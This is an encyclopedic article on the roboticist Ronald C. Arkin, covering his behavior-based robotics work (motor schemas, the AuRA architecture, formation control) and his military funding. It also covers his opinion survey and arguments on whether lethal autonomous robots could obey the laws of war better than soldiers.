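# Ronald C. Arkin: his career in robotics and his turn to robot ethics

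## Education, posts and the Mobile Robot Laboratory

Ronald C. Arkin (born 1949) is an American roboticist and Regents' Professor Emeritus at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta, where he founded the Mobile Robot Laboratory. He made his name in behavior-based robotics, which controls a robot through many simple links from sensing to action that run at once, instead of through one central plan. From about 2004 he turned to the ethics of robots, and Robohub, a robotics news site, counts him among the pioneers of that field. Outside engineering, people mostly know him for arguing that robots that can kill without a human order might one day follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do.

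Arkin spent years getting robots to cross rooms without hitting obstacles. A robot that crosses a factory floor with no driver needs a program that turns sensor readings into a choice of action, and the same kind of program can run an armed vehicle. In *On the Ethical Quandaries of a Practicing Roboticist* (2008), Arkin wrote that the technology he had helped create was moving into warfare "with or without my participation", and that he therefore felt compelled to work on machines able to comply with international law. He held that such machines could eventually behave more ethically in battle than people, a position he himself called "highly controversial". He told the interviewer Ubois that the robots would be "not perfect, but better".

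### Career

Arkin received a bachelor's degree from the University of Michigan in 1971 and a master's from Stevens Institute of Technology in 1977. He then taught at Hawthorne College in Antrim, New Hampshire. Some biographies list him there until 1989, but he could not have worked there full-time that long, since he was a doctoral student in Massachusetts from 1985 and a professor in Atlanta from 1987. His curriculum vitae, Georgia Tech's *Ronald Craig Arkin*, does not settle the dates, because its employment section begins in 1985 and Hawthorne appears only among the honors. He was Faculty Member of the Year there for 1982–83 and sat on the college's engineering advisory board in 1984–85. These entries are consistent with a teaching job that ended or became part-time when he left for graduate school.

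Arkin was in his mid-thirties when he joined the University of Massachusetts Amherst in September 1985 as a research assistant and doctoral candidate. He worked in two groups, the Laboratory for Perceptual Robotics and a computer vision group called VISIONS, and Edward Riseman supervised his doctorate. His thesis, *Towards Cosmopolitan Robots: Intelligent Navigation in Extended Man-Made Environments* (1987), aimed to develop a robot that could find its way around the large built places people use, where no map stays accurate for long. In the same year he published his first paper on motor schemas, small programs that each turn what a robot senses into a direction and strength of movement.

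Georgia Tech hired him as an assistant professor in September 1987, and he stayed for the rest of his career. In 2002 he became the first Regents' Professor in the history of the College of Computing, according to Washington and Lee University's speaker biography, *Ronald C. Arkin*. A year later the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional body in his field, elected him a Fellow. He was also the college's associate dean for research and space planning from October 2008 to June 2017. He spent a year at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm (1997–98), some months at Sony in Tokyo followed by most of a year at a French national robotics laboratory in Toulouse (2005–06), and a year in Brisbane (2017–18).

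Arkin probably stopped running the laboratory in 2022, though sources disagree. The IEEE Computer Society's speaker profile, *Ronald Arkin*, dates his directorship from 1987 to 2022, and his Georgia Tech home page, *Ronald Arkin*, describes it in the past tense. His CV still lists him as director. So does another Georgia Tech profile, *Ronald C. Arkin*, but it is years out of date, since it also lists him as associate dean, a post he left in 2017. He continued his research after giving up the laboratory. His last doctoral student finished in July 2024, and in April 2026 he co-authored a conference paper on how to benchmark the decisions of autonomous weapons.

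### The laboratory's projects and people

The Mobile Robot Laboratory started with a $93,000 university equipment grant and a plan to work on manufacturing. Arkin told Ubois that he chose the subject because "manufacturing was going to pay the bills". A campus manufacturing program provided between $7,200 and $8,000 a year, and military agencies later became much larger sponsors. The first project was titled "Leaving the Guide Behind". Driverless carts in factories generally followed a wire in the floor or a painted line, and Arkin and his student Robin Murphy wanted a robot that could leave the line and steer by what it sensed. Much of the difficulty was in docking, which required the robot to pick out a workstation in a camera image, track it while moving, and pull up close enough to be useful.

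This work also raised a moral problem for Arkin. He wrote in the *Ethical Quandaries* paper that it caused him, in many respects, more soul-searching than either weapons or robot pets. Roboticists like to justify their field by saying it eliminates "dull, dangerous and dirty" jobs. Arkin worried that without social support for the people who held those jobs, the field would merely repeat the upheaval of the earlier industrial revolution. He asked what a researcher owes to others if he can foresee mass unemployment but has no say over how society cushions it, but he did not answer the question.

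In the early 1990s the laboratory began working on robots for nuclear waste storage. The Westinghouse Savannah River Company, which ran a federal nuclear site in South Carolina, paid about $181,000 for a navigation and collision-avoidance system and then about $61,000 for a project on locating drums and recognizing dents in them. The robot had to drive down narrow aisles in a hazardous area. To find dents, Arkin and Juan Carlos Santamaria used structured light: a projector casts a known pattern onto a surface, and a camera detects where the pattern bends. They published a paper on this work in 1995. Arkin's 1996 paper with Douglas MacKenzie covered taking samples from drums with a robot arm on a mobile base.

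Georgia Tech's gallery of the laboratory's pictures includes trash-collecting robots, a Hummer and a helicopter testbed. A student team that Arkin advised won first place in the 1994 robot competition of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

His longest industrial connection was with Sony. Arkin says he consulted for the company for nearly ten years, and his CV gives the dates as 1998 to 2006. He worked on the software of AIBO, a robot dog, and QRIO, a small humanoid. For AIBO, he and his Sony colleagues drew on ethology, the study of animal behavior, and modeled the robot's behavior on that of real dogs. Unlike the factory and waste-store robots, which had practical jobs to do, the Sony robots were meant to produce a feeling in the person watching. Arkin described the goal as inducing pleasant psychological states and, as far as possible, suspending the owner's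 disbelief that the robot is alive, so that they might form a bond lasting years or even a lifetime.

Arkin openly acknowledged that some people find this wrong. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had objected that robot companions intrude on the right of elderly people to stay in contact with the real world. Advertising, cinema and video games also work on people's emotions, and few people think them wicked for it. Arkin made this comparison himself in *From the Battlefield to the Bedroom*, a Georgia Tech essay for general readers, but added that a robot's physical body gives the matter "a special dimension". The comparison seems weakest on Sparrow's point about contact with the real world, because a companion robot, unlike a film, is there every day, perhaps in place of a visitor. Arkin continued the work but asked other roboticists to re-examine their assumption that such machines can only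 enrich their owners' lives. He told Ubois that one of his daughters had more concerns about the Sony robots than about his work for the Department of Defense.

The last of the laboratory's large projects was for the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which teams of robots explored tunnels and caves, mapped them and searched for objects. From 2018 to 2021 the laboratory held a subcontract of about $961,000 on the team from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, where Arkin was a visiting scientist during his year in Brisbane. The team used both ground vehicles and drones. At the final in September 2021 it tied for the top score but placed second, winning $1 million. Arkin was one of many contributors to this result, and the team's main account of it lists thirty authors, including him. His group's papers deal with how to divide the exploring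 among the robots and how one operator can direct them all.

Fourteen people earned doctorates under Arkin between 1992 and 2024. The first, Robin Murphy, wrote on combining readings from several sensors and later became a professor at Texas A&M University. Pransky (2019), in *The Pransky interview*, calls Murphy a co-founder of disaster robotics, the use of robots in search and rescue after a catastrophe. Tucker Balch, who finished in 1998 with a thesis on robot teams whose members learn to behave differently from one another, became a professor at Georgia Tech. Zsolt Kira, who finished in 2010, also joined its faculty. Alan Wagner, who finished in 2009 and is now at Penn State, studied trust between people and robots. Of the four, Wagner has stayed closest to Arkin's later work on robot ethics, and he is a co-author of the 2026 paper on autonomous weapons.

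### Terms from law and ethics

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Arkin often calls it a "lethal autonomous robot". In *From the Battlefield to the Bedroom* he asked, "can a robot pull the trigger on its own?" The definition excludes a drone that flies itself to a target area but waits for a distant pilot to fire, and a robot that picks a target but needs a person to confirm the shot. Arkin and his critics are troubled by cases in which no human directly controls the weapon or confirms the order to kill.

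The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. The Hague and Geneva treaties contain many of them. They apply to all sides, whoever started the war and whoever has the better cause. Lawyers commonly sum them up in four principles:

- Necessity: a force may do only what it needs to do to gain a legitimate military end, and only by means the law allows.
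- Humanity: it may not cause suffering beyond what that end requires.
- Distinction: it must tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and aim attacks only at the former. Arkin usually calls this "discrimination".
- Proportionality: it may not attack if the civilian harm it expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage it expects.

In the *Ethical Quandaries* paper, Arkin treated distinction, proportionality and the limits on suffering as deontological, meaning that they are duties whatever the results. He treated military necessity and the choice of weapon and firing pattern as utilitarian, meaning that they depend on weighing results. He ranked the duties first, so that this weighing takes place only within what they permit. The ranking is clear enough, and it suits an engineer, who can write the duties as limits and let the machine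 choose freely within them. The classification is less clear, because proportionality itself requires weighing civilian lives against military gain, which share no common unit.

For Arkin's purposes, a noncombatant is a civilian, or a fighter who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Nobody may deliberately attack a noncombatant. The part of the definition about fighters is hard for a machine to apply, because a soldier in the same uniform can be a lawful target one moment and a protected person the next.

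Rules of engagement are military orders that set when and how force may be used in a given operation. They must comply with the laws of war, but they can be stricter. A commander might forbid all fire near a certain village, even at lawful targets. A soldier or a robot must therefore follow both the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which change from one mission to the next.

Robot ethics is the study of what people ought to do in designing, selling and using robots. Machine ethics is the attempt to make a machine's own decisions follow ethical or legal rules. Writers do not always keep the two apart. Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, used "robot ethic" to cover the ethical systems built into robots, the conduct of people who design and use them, and the way people treat them. Asaro argued that its main purpose should be to prevent robots from doing harm,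 and that puzzles about the moral status of robots should come second. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, are doing machine ethics. They argued that as people move further from the point of decision, someone has to ensure that the robots themselves keep to moral standards, in eldercare and childcare as well as in war.

Arkin worked on both robot ethics and machine ethics. Robot ethics includes the question of whether to accept money from Sony to make lonely people fond of a robot dog, and whether to accept money from the Army. His ethical governor, a software module that checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules, belongs to machine ethics. Such a module can act only at the point where a robot's control program selects the next action, and Arkin had been building control programs since Amherst.

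## How Arkin's robots combine simple behaviors

When Arkin began his doctorate in 1985, most researchers divided a mobile robot's control program into three parts that ran in order. The first turned sensor readings into a model of the surroundings, the second used that model to make a plan, and the third carried out the plan. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) gives two reasons this "sense-plan-act" scheme worked badly. Planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and if a step had an unexpected result, the robot still went on to the next step, which no longer suited the situation. Gat, who built robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, writes of researchers having to chase a robot to press its emergency stop button.

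Behavior-based control doesn't use a model or a plan to choose each movement, so the robot can react about as fast as its sensors deliver data. But the small programs that run side by side in the robot often produce conflicting commands. If a chair stands between the robot and a door, one program tells it to go forward and another tells it to turn away, and it can't do both at once.

Rodney Brooks of MIT had published the best-known solution, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). He built the control program in layers. The bottom layer kept the robot from touching things, the second made it wander, and the third sent it toward distant places that looked reachable. Brooks debugged the bottom layer thoroughly and then never altered it. Each new layer could take control by replacing signals inside the layers below with its own. If a higher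 layer produced nothing in time, the lower ones still kept the robot out of trouble.

Robots built this way were soon moving around laboratories much faster than robots that relied on planning, but there seemed to be a limit to what they could do. The most ambitious, Herbert, fetched soda cans from offices, and Gat found no record of it completing the whole task without a fault. Gat also quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom can force a redesign of the whole system. Hartley added that low-level behavior should sometimes override high-level behavior.

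Arkin's robots did not rank their behaviors. Every active behavior contributed to the movement at every moment, some more strongly than others, and the robot followed the combined result. He described this arrangement as "soup-like", with no layers. It differed a little less from Brooks's approach than it seems to, since Brooks's obstacle-avoidance module also added up repulsive forces, and the overriding took place between layers. Arkin credited the idea of steering by imaginary forces to earlier work on "potential fields", above all by Bruce Krogh. He extended it from obstacles and goals to many kinds of behavior, such as keeping to a sidewalk or following a person, and let the set of active behaviors change as the robot moved.

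### Motor schemas

The unit of this system is the motor schema. Arkin proposed it while he was still at Amherst, in *Motor schema based navigation for a mobile robot* (Arkin, 1987), and *Motor Schema — Based Mobile Robot Navigation* (Arkin, 1989) gave a fuller account. He took the word "schema" from psychology and neurology, and part of the design from a model of frog behavior by the brain theorist Michael Arbib and his colleague House. In their model, a frog reaches a worm on the far side of a fence by combining a field that attracts it to prey with a field that repels it from the barrier. Arkin turned the attraction into a schema called move-to-goal and the repulsion into one called avoid-static-obstacle.

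Each motor schema contains a perceptual schema, a routine that extracts from the sensors only the information that the behavior needs. Suppose the camera image shows an odd patch on the ground ahead. The program starts an avoid-static-obstacle schema, along with a perceptual schema to watch the patch. The motor schema outputs nothing until the evidence for an obstacle passes a threshold. If the patch proves to be a shadow, the program deletes both schemas. If it is a rock, the motor schema outputs a vector, a quantity with a direction and a strength, pointing away from the rock. A second rock gets a second copy of the schema, so the number of schemas running can't be known in advance.

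The program multiplies each vector by a gain, a number that sets the importance of that behavior, and adds the results. It checks that the total is within the robot's limits and sends it to the motors as a speed and direction. Then it repeats the cycle with fresh sensor data. This takes little computation because each schema calculates only the vector at the robot's current position, not the whole field of forces.

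Arkin's *Three-dimensional Motor Schema Based Navigation*, a paper on extending the method to docking in space, gives the formula for the strength of the repulsion from an obstacle. The strength depends on the distance d from the robot to the obstacle's center, the obstacle's radius R, the gain G, and the "sphere of influence" S, beyond which the robot ignores the obstacle.

- If d is greater than S, the strength is 0.
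- If d is between R and S, the strength is G × (S − d) / (S − R).
- If d is R or less, the strength is infinite.

The repulsion is zero at distance S and rises linearly to G at the obstacle's edge, where it becomes infinite. In the 1989 version, the program first enlarges each obstacle to allow for the robot's size, so R is both a radius and a safety margin.

Suppose a robot uses the settings that Arkin and his student Tucker Balch later chose for a simulation: a gain of 0.8 for the goal, and for obstacles a gain of 1.5, a sphere of influence of 50 meters and a minimum range of 5 meters, used here as R. The goal lies due east, and the only obstacle is 32 meters due north. The goal contributes 0.8 toward the east, and the obstacle contributes 1.5 × (50 − 32) / (50 − 5), or 0.6, toward the south. Their sum is a vector of length 1.0 that points about 37 degrees south of east, and the robot sets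 off in that direction.

In this example the obstacle was never in the robot's way. The formula includes the distance to an obstacle but not the robot's direction of travel, so the robot swerves away from things it would have passed safely. The swerve is smaller when the obstacle is farther away. A programmer can also reduce it by choosing a smaller sphere of influence, but then the robot reacts later to real dangers. The sphere can also depend on the robot's certainty that the obstacle exists. In his 1989 simulations, Arkin gave an obstacle no influence until that certainty reached 50%, and then let the sphere grow with the certainty.

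Arkin tried the method on HARV, a wheeled research robot with ultrasonic sensors. With obstacle avoidance alone, HARV stood still until someone walked up to it, then backed off and settled somewhere new, so people could herd it around the laboratory. With a forward drive added, it traveled down the middle of corridors because the two walls repelled it equally, though it had no model of a corridor. Doorways were harder because the door frame repelled it from both sides of the gap it had to enter. Good results required a 45-degree approach and gains tuned by hand. HARV was also slow, moving at 0.3 to 0.4 feet per second, because each ultrasonic scan took two or three seconds to collect and interpret. In tight spots it swung from side to side as it acted on old readings. These runs were demonstrations, and Arkin did not report how many succeeded or failed.

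### When the vectors cancel

The commands can add up to zero. With the settings above, if the obstacle is due east, directly between the robot and its goal, the repulsion at 26 meters is 1.5 × 24 / 45, or 0.8. This exactly cancels the attraction of the goal, so the robot stops in open ground.

A tiny push can free the robot from this spot, because once it is slightly to one side, the repulsion no longer points straight back and the sideways part carries it around the obstacle. Arkin therefore added a noise schema, which outputs a weak vector in a random direction and holds that direction long enough to shift the robot. In the simulation, the noise schema's gain was 0.1, compared with 0.8 for the goal.

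Noise helps a robot much less in a dead end closed on three sides, which roboticists call a box canyon. There the combined forces push the robot back to the same place from every nearby point. Such traps, called local minima, are the method's main weakness. HARV got stuck in one at the end of a corridor with closed doors, where it rocked about like "a fly at a window", in Arkin's phrase, until somebody opened the doors.

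One remedy is to let schemas communicate. If an obstacle completely blocks a sidewalk, the stay-on-path schema detects that the robot has stopped and weakens its own output. The robot then steps off the sidewalk, passes the obstacle and returns. In a hallway, weakening the schema would send the robot into a wall, so the programmer prevents this and the robot has to get another route from its planner.

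Balch and Arkin (1993), in *Avoiding the Past*, gave the robot a local memory of where it had been and made it avoid those places. As the robot covers the floor of a box canyon, it starts to avoid the canyon itself and works its way out. They tested this in simulation and on real robots. The method departs somewhat from reactive control, which tries to do without memory, but a record of visited places is far easier to keep than a model of the world. Ram and colleagues (1997), in *Case-Based Reactive Navigation*, objected that a purely reactive robot makes no more use of a behavior that has worked well than of any other. They proposed that the robot switch between sets of behaviors to suit its surroundings and adjust the behaviors' settings from experience.

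### AuRA, a planner above the schemas

Even with these remedies, a robot still needs a way to choose which building to go to. Arkin introduced his Autonomous Robot Architecture (AuRA) in his 1987 thesis. In this hybrid deliberative/reactive architecture, a planner above the schemas chooses goals and the fast reactive behaviors that carry them out. He later added the ethical governor to AuRA.

Planning in AuRA has three levels. A mission planner holds the overall task. A navigator searches a stored map, which divides the open ground into simple regions, and produces a route of straight legs. For each leg in turn, a pilot selects motor and perceptual schemas and their settings. For a leg along a sidewalk, the pilot might start stay-on-path, avoid-static-obstacle and a routine that looks for the next intersection. The schemas then control the robot without consulting the map.

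The planner resumes work only if the schemas fail. AuRA detects failure when the robot's speed drops to almost nothing before it reaches the goal, which indicates a local minimum, or when a deadline passes, which can mean the robot is going around in circles. While the robot travels, a module called the cartographer builds a map of what the sensors detect. The planner looks for a new route in this map first, and in the stored map if that fails.

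In *Planning to Behave*, Arkin and MacKenzie criticized subsumption for lacking a good way to bring in knowledge of the world or to change the robot's aims when circumstances change. They argued that without a planner like theirs to choose the settings, people must reconfigure the robot by hand for each new environment or accept general settings that perform worse everywhere. As evidence, they showed only a simulated run of a mobile robot with an arm. They said hardware tests were under way and acknowledged that they had not finished integrating the highest level of planning.

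They called AuRA "among the first" hybrid designs, which is fair for a system in a 1987 thesis. But the version that other laboratories adopted developed separately. According to Gat, three groups arrived at similar designs around 1991, with a component between the planner and the reactive controller that chooses the next behavior as events unfold. He traces the earliest description of such a system to a 1989 thesis by Firby. Gat's explanation of why these designs succeeded also fits AuRA. A plan or a map can go out of date, so fast control should depend on it as little as possible. Sensors also fail, so a robot whose sonar stops detecting a wall should remember that the wall was there a moment ago.

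### Robots in formation

The most thorough test of blended behaviors was a study of robots moving in formation, part of a Pentagon project to build a robotic scout platoon. In *Behavior-based Formation Control for Multi-robot Teams*, Balch and Arkin (1999) had four robots travel in a line (side by side), a column (one behind another), a diamond, or a V-shaped wedge. They added one new schema, maintain-formation, whose vector points to the robot's proper place. The vector is at full strength when the robot is far from that place and weakens as it gets close.

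Balch and Arkin compared two ways for a robot to work out its proper place. It could measure from the average position of all four robots, called the unit center, or from a leader that drove on without adjusting to the formation. In one set of simulations, the robots drove 250 meters, turned right and drove another 250. In another, they drove 500 meters across a field where obstacles 10 to 15 meters wide covered 2% of the ground. Each combination was run ten times. The robots were supposed to keep 50 meters apart, and the table gives their average distance from their proper places, in meters.

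| Formation | Turn, unit center | Turn, leader | Obstacles, unit center | Obstacles, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 6.8 | 11.4 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Wedge | 9.4 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 9.5 |
| Column | 8.4 | 21.1 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| Line | 8.5 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 9.4 |

The column did best among obstacles, since it is narrow and the robots behind can follow the first one around. With the unit center, it was out of formation 23% of the time, against 36 to 39% for the other shapes. It did worst when turning behind a leader, because the last robot is 150 meters back and has to swing through a wide arc. On the obstacle course, using the unit center worked better than following a leader in every shape. Balch and Arkin suggest that this is because a robot stuck behind an obstacle holds back the average position, and so holds back the other three. The robots seemed to wait for one another, though no one had programmed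 them to. Results varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of 17.3 meters for the column turning behind a leader, so some of the smaller differences in the table mean little.

The gains in the study also show why the infinite repulsion is needed. When the goal and the robot's place in formation lie in the same direction, their combined attraction can reach 1.8, while an obstacle's repulsion reaches at most 1.5 before the robot gets to the obstacle's edge. Without the infinite value, the robot could drive into the obstacle.

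Balch and Arkin contrasted their method with earlier simulations by Lynne Parker, whose robots used subsumption and so could avoid a hazard or move into formation, but not both at once. But they did not test the two methods against each other, and Parker had published no results with obstacles. The study therefore shows that blending works for this task, but gives little evidence of how much better it is than overriding.

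In the laboratory, two small robots named Shannon and Sally held column, wedge and line formations around wastebaskets in an area of about 10 by 5 meters. Balch and Arkin switched off the noise schema for these runs because the real sensors supplied enough noise. In the summer of 1995, two driverless Army Humvees covered a kilometer of open ground while changing from column to wedge to line and back. Their software took votes from each behavior on 30 steering angles and chose the winner, rather than adding vectors. For speed, it always took the lowest vote, so a vehicle that had fallen behind could not speed up to catch up. The formation behaviors worked on this system after some rewriting. A bigger limitation was the radio link, which delivered position reports up to seven seconds late.

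### The 1998 book and what came after

*Behavior-Based Robotics* (Arkin, 1998), a textbook of nearly 500 pages from MIT Press, covers this work and that of other laboratories. Arbib, whose frog models had shaped the first schemas, wrote the foreword. Arkin described robot control as a spectrum from heavy planning to pure reaction, and treated the choice between them as an engineering decision that depends on the task and the surroundings. He put a chapter on animal behavior before the robot architectures because he held that biology offers working examples of how to act quickly on limited information. Later parts cover learning, perception and teams of robots.

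The publisher called the book the "first true survey" of the field. Shurville's article *Robots for the real world*, in the *Times Higher Education*, recommended it to new research students as "an excellent primer and source of reference". Shurville thought its technical history would help them see why philosophical issues matter as much as engineering theory in building robots.

Since then, learning has taken over much of the work that Arkin and his students did by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026) says this method has had substantial success over the past decade, especially with deep neural networks. A trained network can replace both the hand-written link from sensing to movement and hand-tuned gains, such as those HARV needed to get through a door. But a large network is harder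 to inspect, because its weights don't allow the kind of calculation that shows, from the formula and the gains, why a schema-based robot turned 37 degrees.

The division between planning and reaction has lasted better. In the textbook *Introduction to AI Robotics*, Robin Murphy (2019), Arkin's first doctoral student, says that "after years of exploration" the field has settled on a standard architecture, with reactive behaviors at the bottom and deliberation above them. Researchers are still working on how much a moving robot should remember, the question that box canyons raised for Balch and Arkin. The 2026 paper studies this question for agents navigating surroundings that keep changing.

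## From military funding to the ethics of lethal robots

The US military began paying for Arkin's research in 1989, two years after he arrived at Georgia Tech, and went on doing so for three decades. Arkin's CV lists the grants. The table gives a selection of the military ones up to his first project on ethics, including the four largest:

| Years | Sponsor | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–92 | Office of Naval Research | Control systems that tolerate faults (as co-investigator) | $419,109 |
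| 1993–97 | ARPA, Office of Naval Research | Robot teams in hostile environments | $659,567 |
| 1998–2000 | DARPA | Tactical mobile robot teams | $1,209,162 |
| 1999–2003 | DARPA | Learning in hybrid robot software | $2,044,951 |
| 2001–02 | DARPA, through the contractor SAIC | Unmanned Ground Combat Vehicle | $233,790 |
| 2002–05 | DARPA, Office of Naval Research | Adaptive robot teams for situational awareness | $1,338,282 (Georgia Tech's share) |
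| 2006–09 | Army Research Office | "An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment" | $290,437 |

ARPA was DARPA's name for part of the 1990s. The civilian National Science Foundation gave Arkin much less, and its largest grant to him that decade was $300,000. Much of the military work was on problems that also arise in civilian robotics, such as coordination and learning. But in the *Ethical Quandaries* paper, Arkin cited the combat vehicle program as an example of his work on software for "autonomous weapons-bearing unmanned vehicle systems".

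Arkin took military funding but did only unclassified research. He told Ubois that he was happy to work with the military as long as nobody restricted his right to publish. Publishing lets critics read his work but doesn't limit who can use it. In *Military Robotics and the Robotics Community's Responsibility*, Arkin (2011) wrote that somebody will eventually find a military use for any valuable idea in robotics. He concluded that roboticists should admit their "complicity" whether or not they take military funding.

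### What turned him to ethics

Arkin was working on robot ethics before the Army began funding his first ethics project in July 2006, so that grant probably did not lead him to the subject. In January 2004 he spoke at the first international symposium on "roboethics", held in San Remo, Italy, in the villa where Alfred Nobel spent his last years. The same year he became founding co-chair of a committee on robot ethics in the IEEE's robotics society. In February 2006 he gave a talk in Genoa subtitled "Towards an Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment", almost the same name as the Army grant.

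Arkin described the change to Ubois as a "perfect storm" of events. One was the San Remo meeting, where he heard from the Vatican and from Pugwash, an organization of scientists concerned about weapons. Another was a video he saw after discussions with military colleagues. It showed an Apache helicopter, probably a mile or two away, firing on suspected insurgents who were planting roadside bombs. Arkin thought the crew acted correctly in killing the first two. He thought what happened to another man, on a superior officer's command, came close to violating the Geneva Conventions, and he referred to the rules on wounded people. No robot was involved, "but it could have" been, he said. He raised the matter with the sponsors who were present, and he told Ubois, "It kind of woke me up."

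He also created a course on robots and society, which came to satisfy his college's ethics requirement. He assigned parts of the Unabomber's manifesto, which argues for giving up such technology altogether, and asked students to criticize his own research as a case study.

Military funding still mattered because it put him among the people who would use armed robots and gave him a part in building them. He told Ubois that he worked on ethical rules for weapons rather than for, say, a robot babysitter partly because in war "the law is clear". Military work seems to have supplied the problem and later paid for research on it, while other events led him to treat it as an ethical one. He kept his sponsors after turning to ethics, and the Office of Naval Research gave his group $1,975,000 for work on robot teams between 2008 and 2014.

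Other researchers had refused such money. Arkin mentioned Benjamin Kuipers, a roboticist then at the University of Texas at Austin, who as a Quaker had turned down military funding throughout his career without condemning colleagues who took it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, also refused, and Arkin said he demeaned those who accepted. Arkin admired Wiener's stance but thought it had failed. He believed the defense industry overrode Wiener's objections and that Wiener's rhetoric damaged cybernetics. Arkin preferred to stay involved and "put a rudder into the ship".

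Wiener's example only partly supports this choice. It suggests that one famous scientist's protest did not stop military research, but it doesn't show that a scientist on the inside can steer it. Kuipers's example shows that a researcher can refuse military funding without the confrontation Arkin disliked.

### The opinion survey

The Army grant paid for software to keep a robot's actions within the laws of war, and for a survey of what people thought about robots that kill. Arkin ran the survey online in 2007 with his doctoral student Lilia Moshkina. They analyzed 430 responses in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. Of the respondents, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap. The other 116 had none of this experience and represented the general public.

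The survey compared a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including whether to kill. Respondents rated how acceptable each would be in six roles, and then in four situations where it would take human life: open warfare and covert operations, each at home and abroad. The table shows the percentage who agreed or strongly agreed that it was acceptable.

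| | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six roles | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| Average of four situations involving killing | 68% | 56% | 33% |
| Killing in covert operations at home | 58% | 46% | 22% |

Respondents readily accepted robots as scouts but were much less accepting of roles where robots might use force on civilians. An average of 45% of policymakers accepted an autonomous robot in situations that involved killing, compared with 25% of the general public. In his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) reported that 56% of all respondents rejected killing by such robots.

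The questions asked people to assume that the robot would follow the same rules as a human soldier, and most respondents still objected. That assumption makes the result more awkward for Arkin, because his case for lethal robots rests on their obeying the law.

Two-thirds of respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59% thought a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order. If an autonomous robot killed someone by mistake, 77% would hold senior commanders significantly responsible, 71% the designer and 41% the robot. Of the respondents, 53% saw saving civilian lives as a significant benefit of military robots, and 67% saw the risk to civilian lives as a significant concern.

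These figures describe only the people who answered. Respondents volunteered after seeing notices in robotics newsletters, online groups and magazines, or at Arkin's talks. Only 11% were women. Moshkina and Arkin e-mailed 268 state legislators and got 13 replies. They acknowledged these problems and ran statistical tests only on the roboticists, whom they had reached most widely. Of the 87 people who did not finish the survey, 43% stopped where the questions about roles and killing began, which Moshkina and Arkin attributed to discomfort with the subject. If they were right, the survey lost some of the strongest opponents, and the true level of acceptance may be lower than the survey found.

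### The argument that robots could behave better than soldiers

Arkin made his case in several papers and interviews between 2007 and 2016. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. War will continue.
2. Armed forces will use autonomous weapons.
3. Soldiers sometimes break the laws of war, and combat now moves too fast for them to judge well.
4. A robot need not protect itself, and it feels no fear, anger or frustration.
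5. Engineers should therefore build robots that obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

It is hard to deny that war will continue, though many people think particular wars are avoidable. In a separate paper on the roboticists in the survey, Moshkina and Arkin reported that 36% considered wars mostly avoidable and 43% considered them neither avoidable nor inevitable. Arkin's argument depends only on some wars happening, but it is harder to defend if robots make wars more frequent. A government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may go to war more readily, and 69% of survey respondents thought robots would make wars easier to start, while 5% thought robots would make wars harder to start.

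Arkin told Ubois that precision-guided weapons and others that strike from a distance already have this effect, so robots would not be special. He added that a BBC interviewer had suggested to him that robots could send video from the front line into American living rooms, where the violence might turn people against war. In the first reply he concedes the point, and the second is a guess about how viewers would react. The objection matters because more frequent wars could cancel the benefit he hoped for. If robots halved the civilian deaths in each war but doubled the number of wars, the total number of civilian deaths would stay the same.

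Even the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a leading critic of autonomous weapons, expected weapons to become more autonomous as the pace of war increased, according to Arkin, Wagner and Duncan in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. But calling these weapons inevitable can become an excuse for building them. If every expert joins in because others would do the work anyway, together they help to make it happen. Arkin himself pointed out to Ubois that countries had banned blinding lasers and dumdum bullets, so armies are not always free to use the weapons that engineers can build.

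Arkin treated the technology's inevitability as a reason to steer it toward ethical use, not as an excuse. Inevitability is a good reason to work on safeguards for weapons that other people are building, but a weaker reason to help build them, as he had also done.

In the *Ethical Quandaries* paper, Arkin cited a mental health survey of troops in Iraq, published by the Army Surgeon General's Office in November 2006, as evidence that soldiers "tolerate and commit illegal acts" in wartime. He also believed that the vast majority do their best, as he wrote in notes for the radio program The World shortly before his 2009 book on lethal robots came out. The survey is evidence of human failings, but it can't show that a machine would do better.

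Even perfect obedience to the law would not protect every civilian. Under the principle of double effect, an attack may be lawful even if the attacker foresees civilian deaths, as long as he does not intend them and they are not out of proportion to the military gain. Arkin wanted robots to meet the philosopher Michael Walzer's stricter standard of "double intention", which also requires the attacker to actively try to reduce the danger to civilians.

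A robot might meet that standard more easily because it can take risks that a soldier would not. Soldiers who kill civilians often say they acted in self-defense. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argued that a robot has no such excuse, so it "can and should value civilian lives above" its own survival. They conceded that nothing guarantees an army will program it that way, and an army might be reluctant to lose an expensive machine. A robot without fear or anger also lacks pity, which can stop a soldier from firing when the law would allow it. Many survey respondents seem to have recognized this problem, since 59% thought sympathy would be useful in a military robot and 49% thought the same of guilt, while only 11% favored anger.

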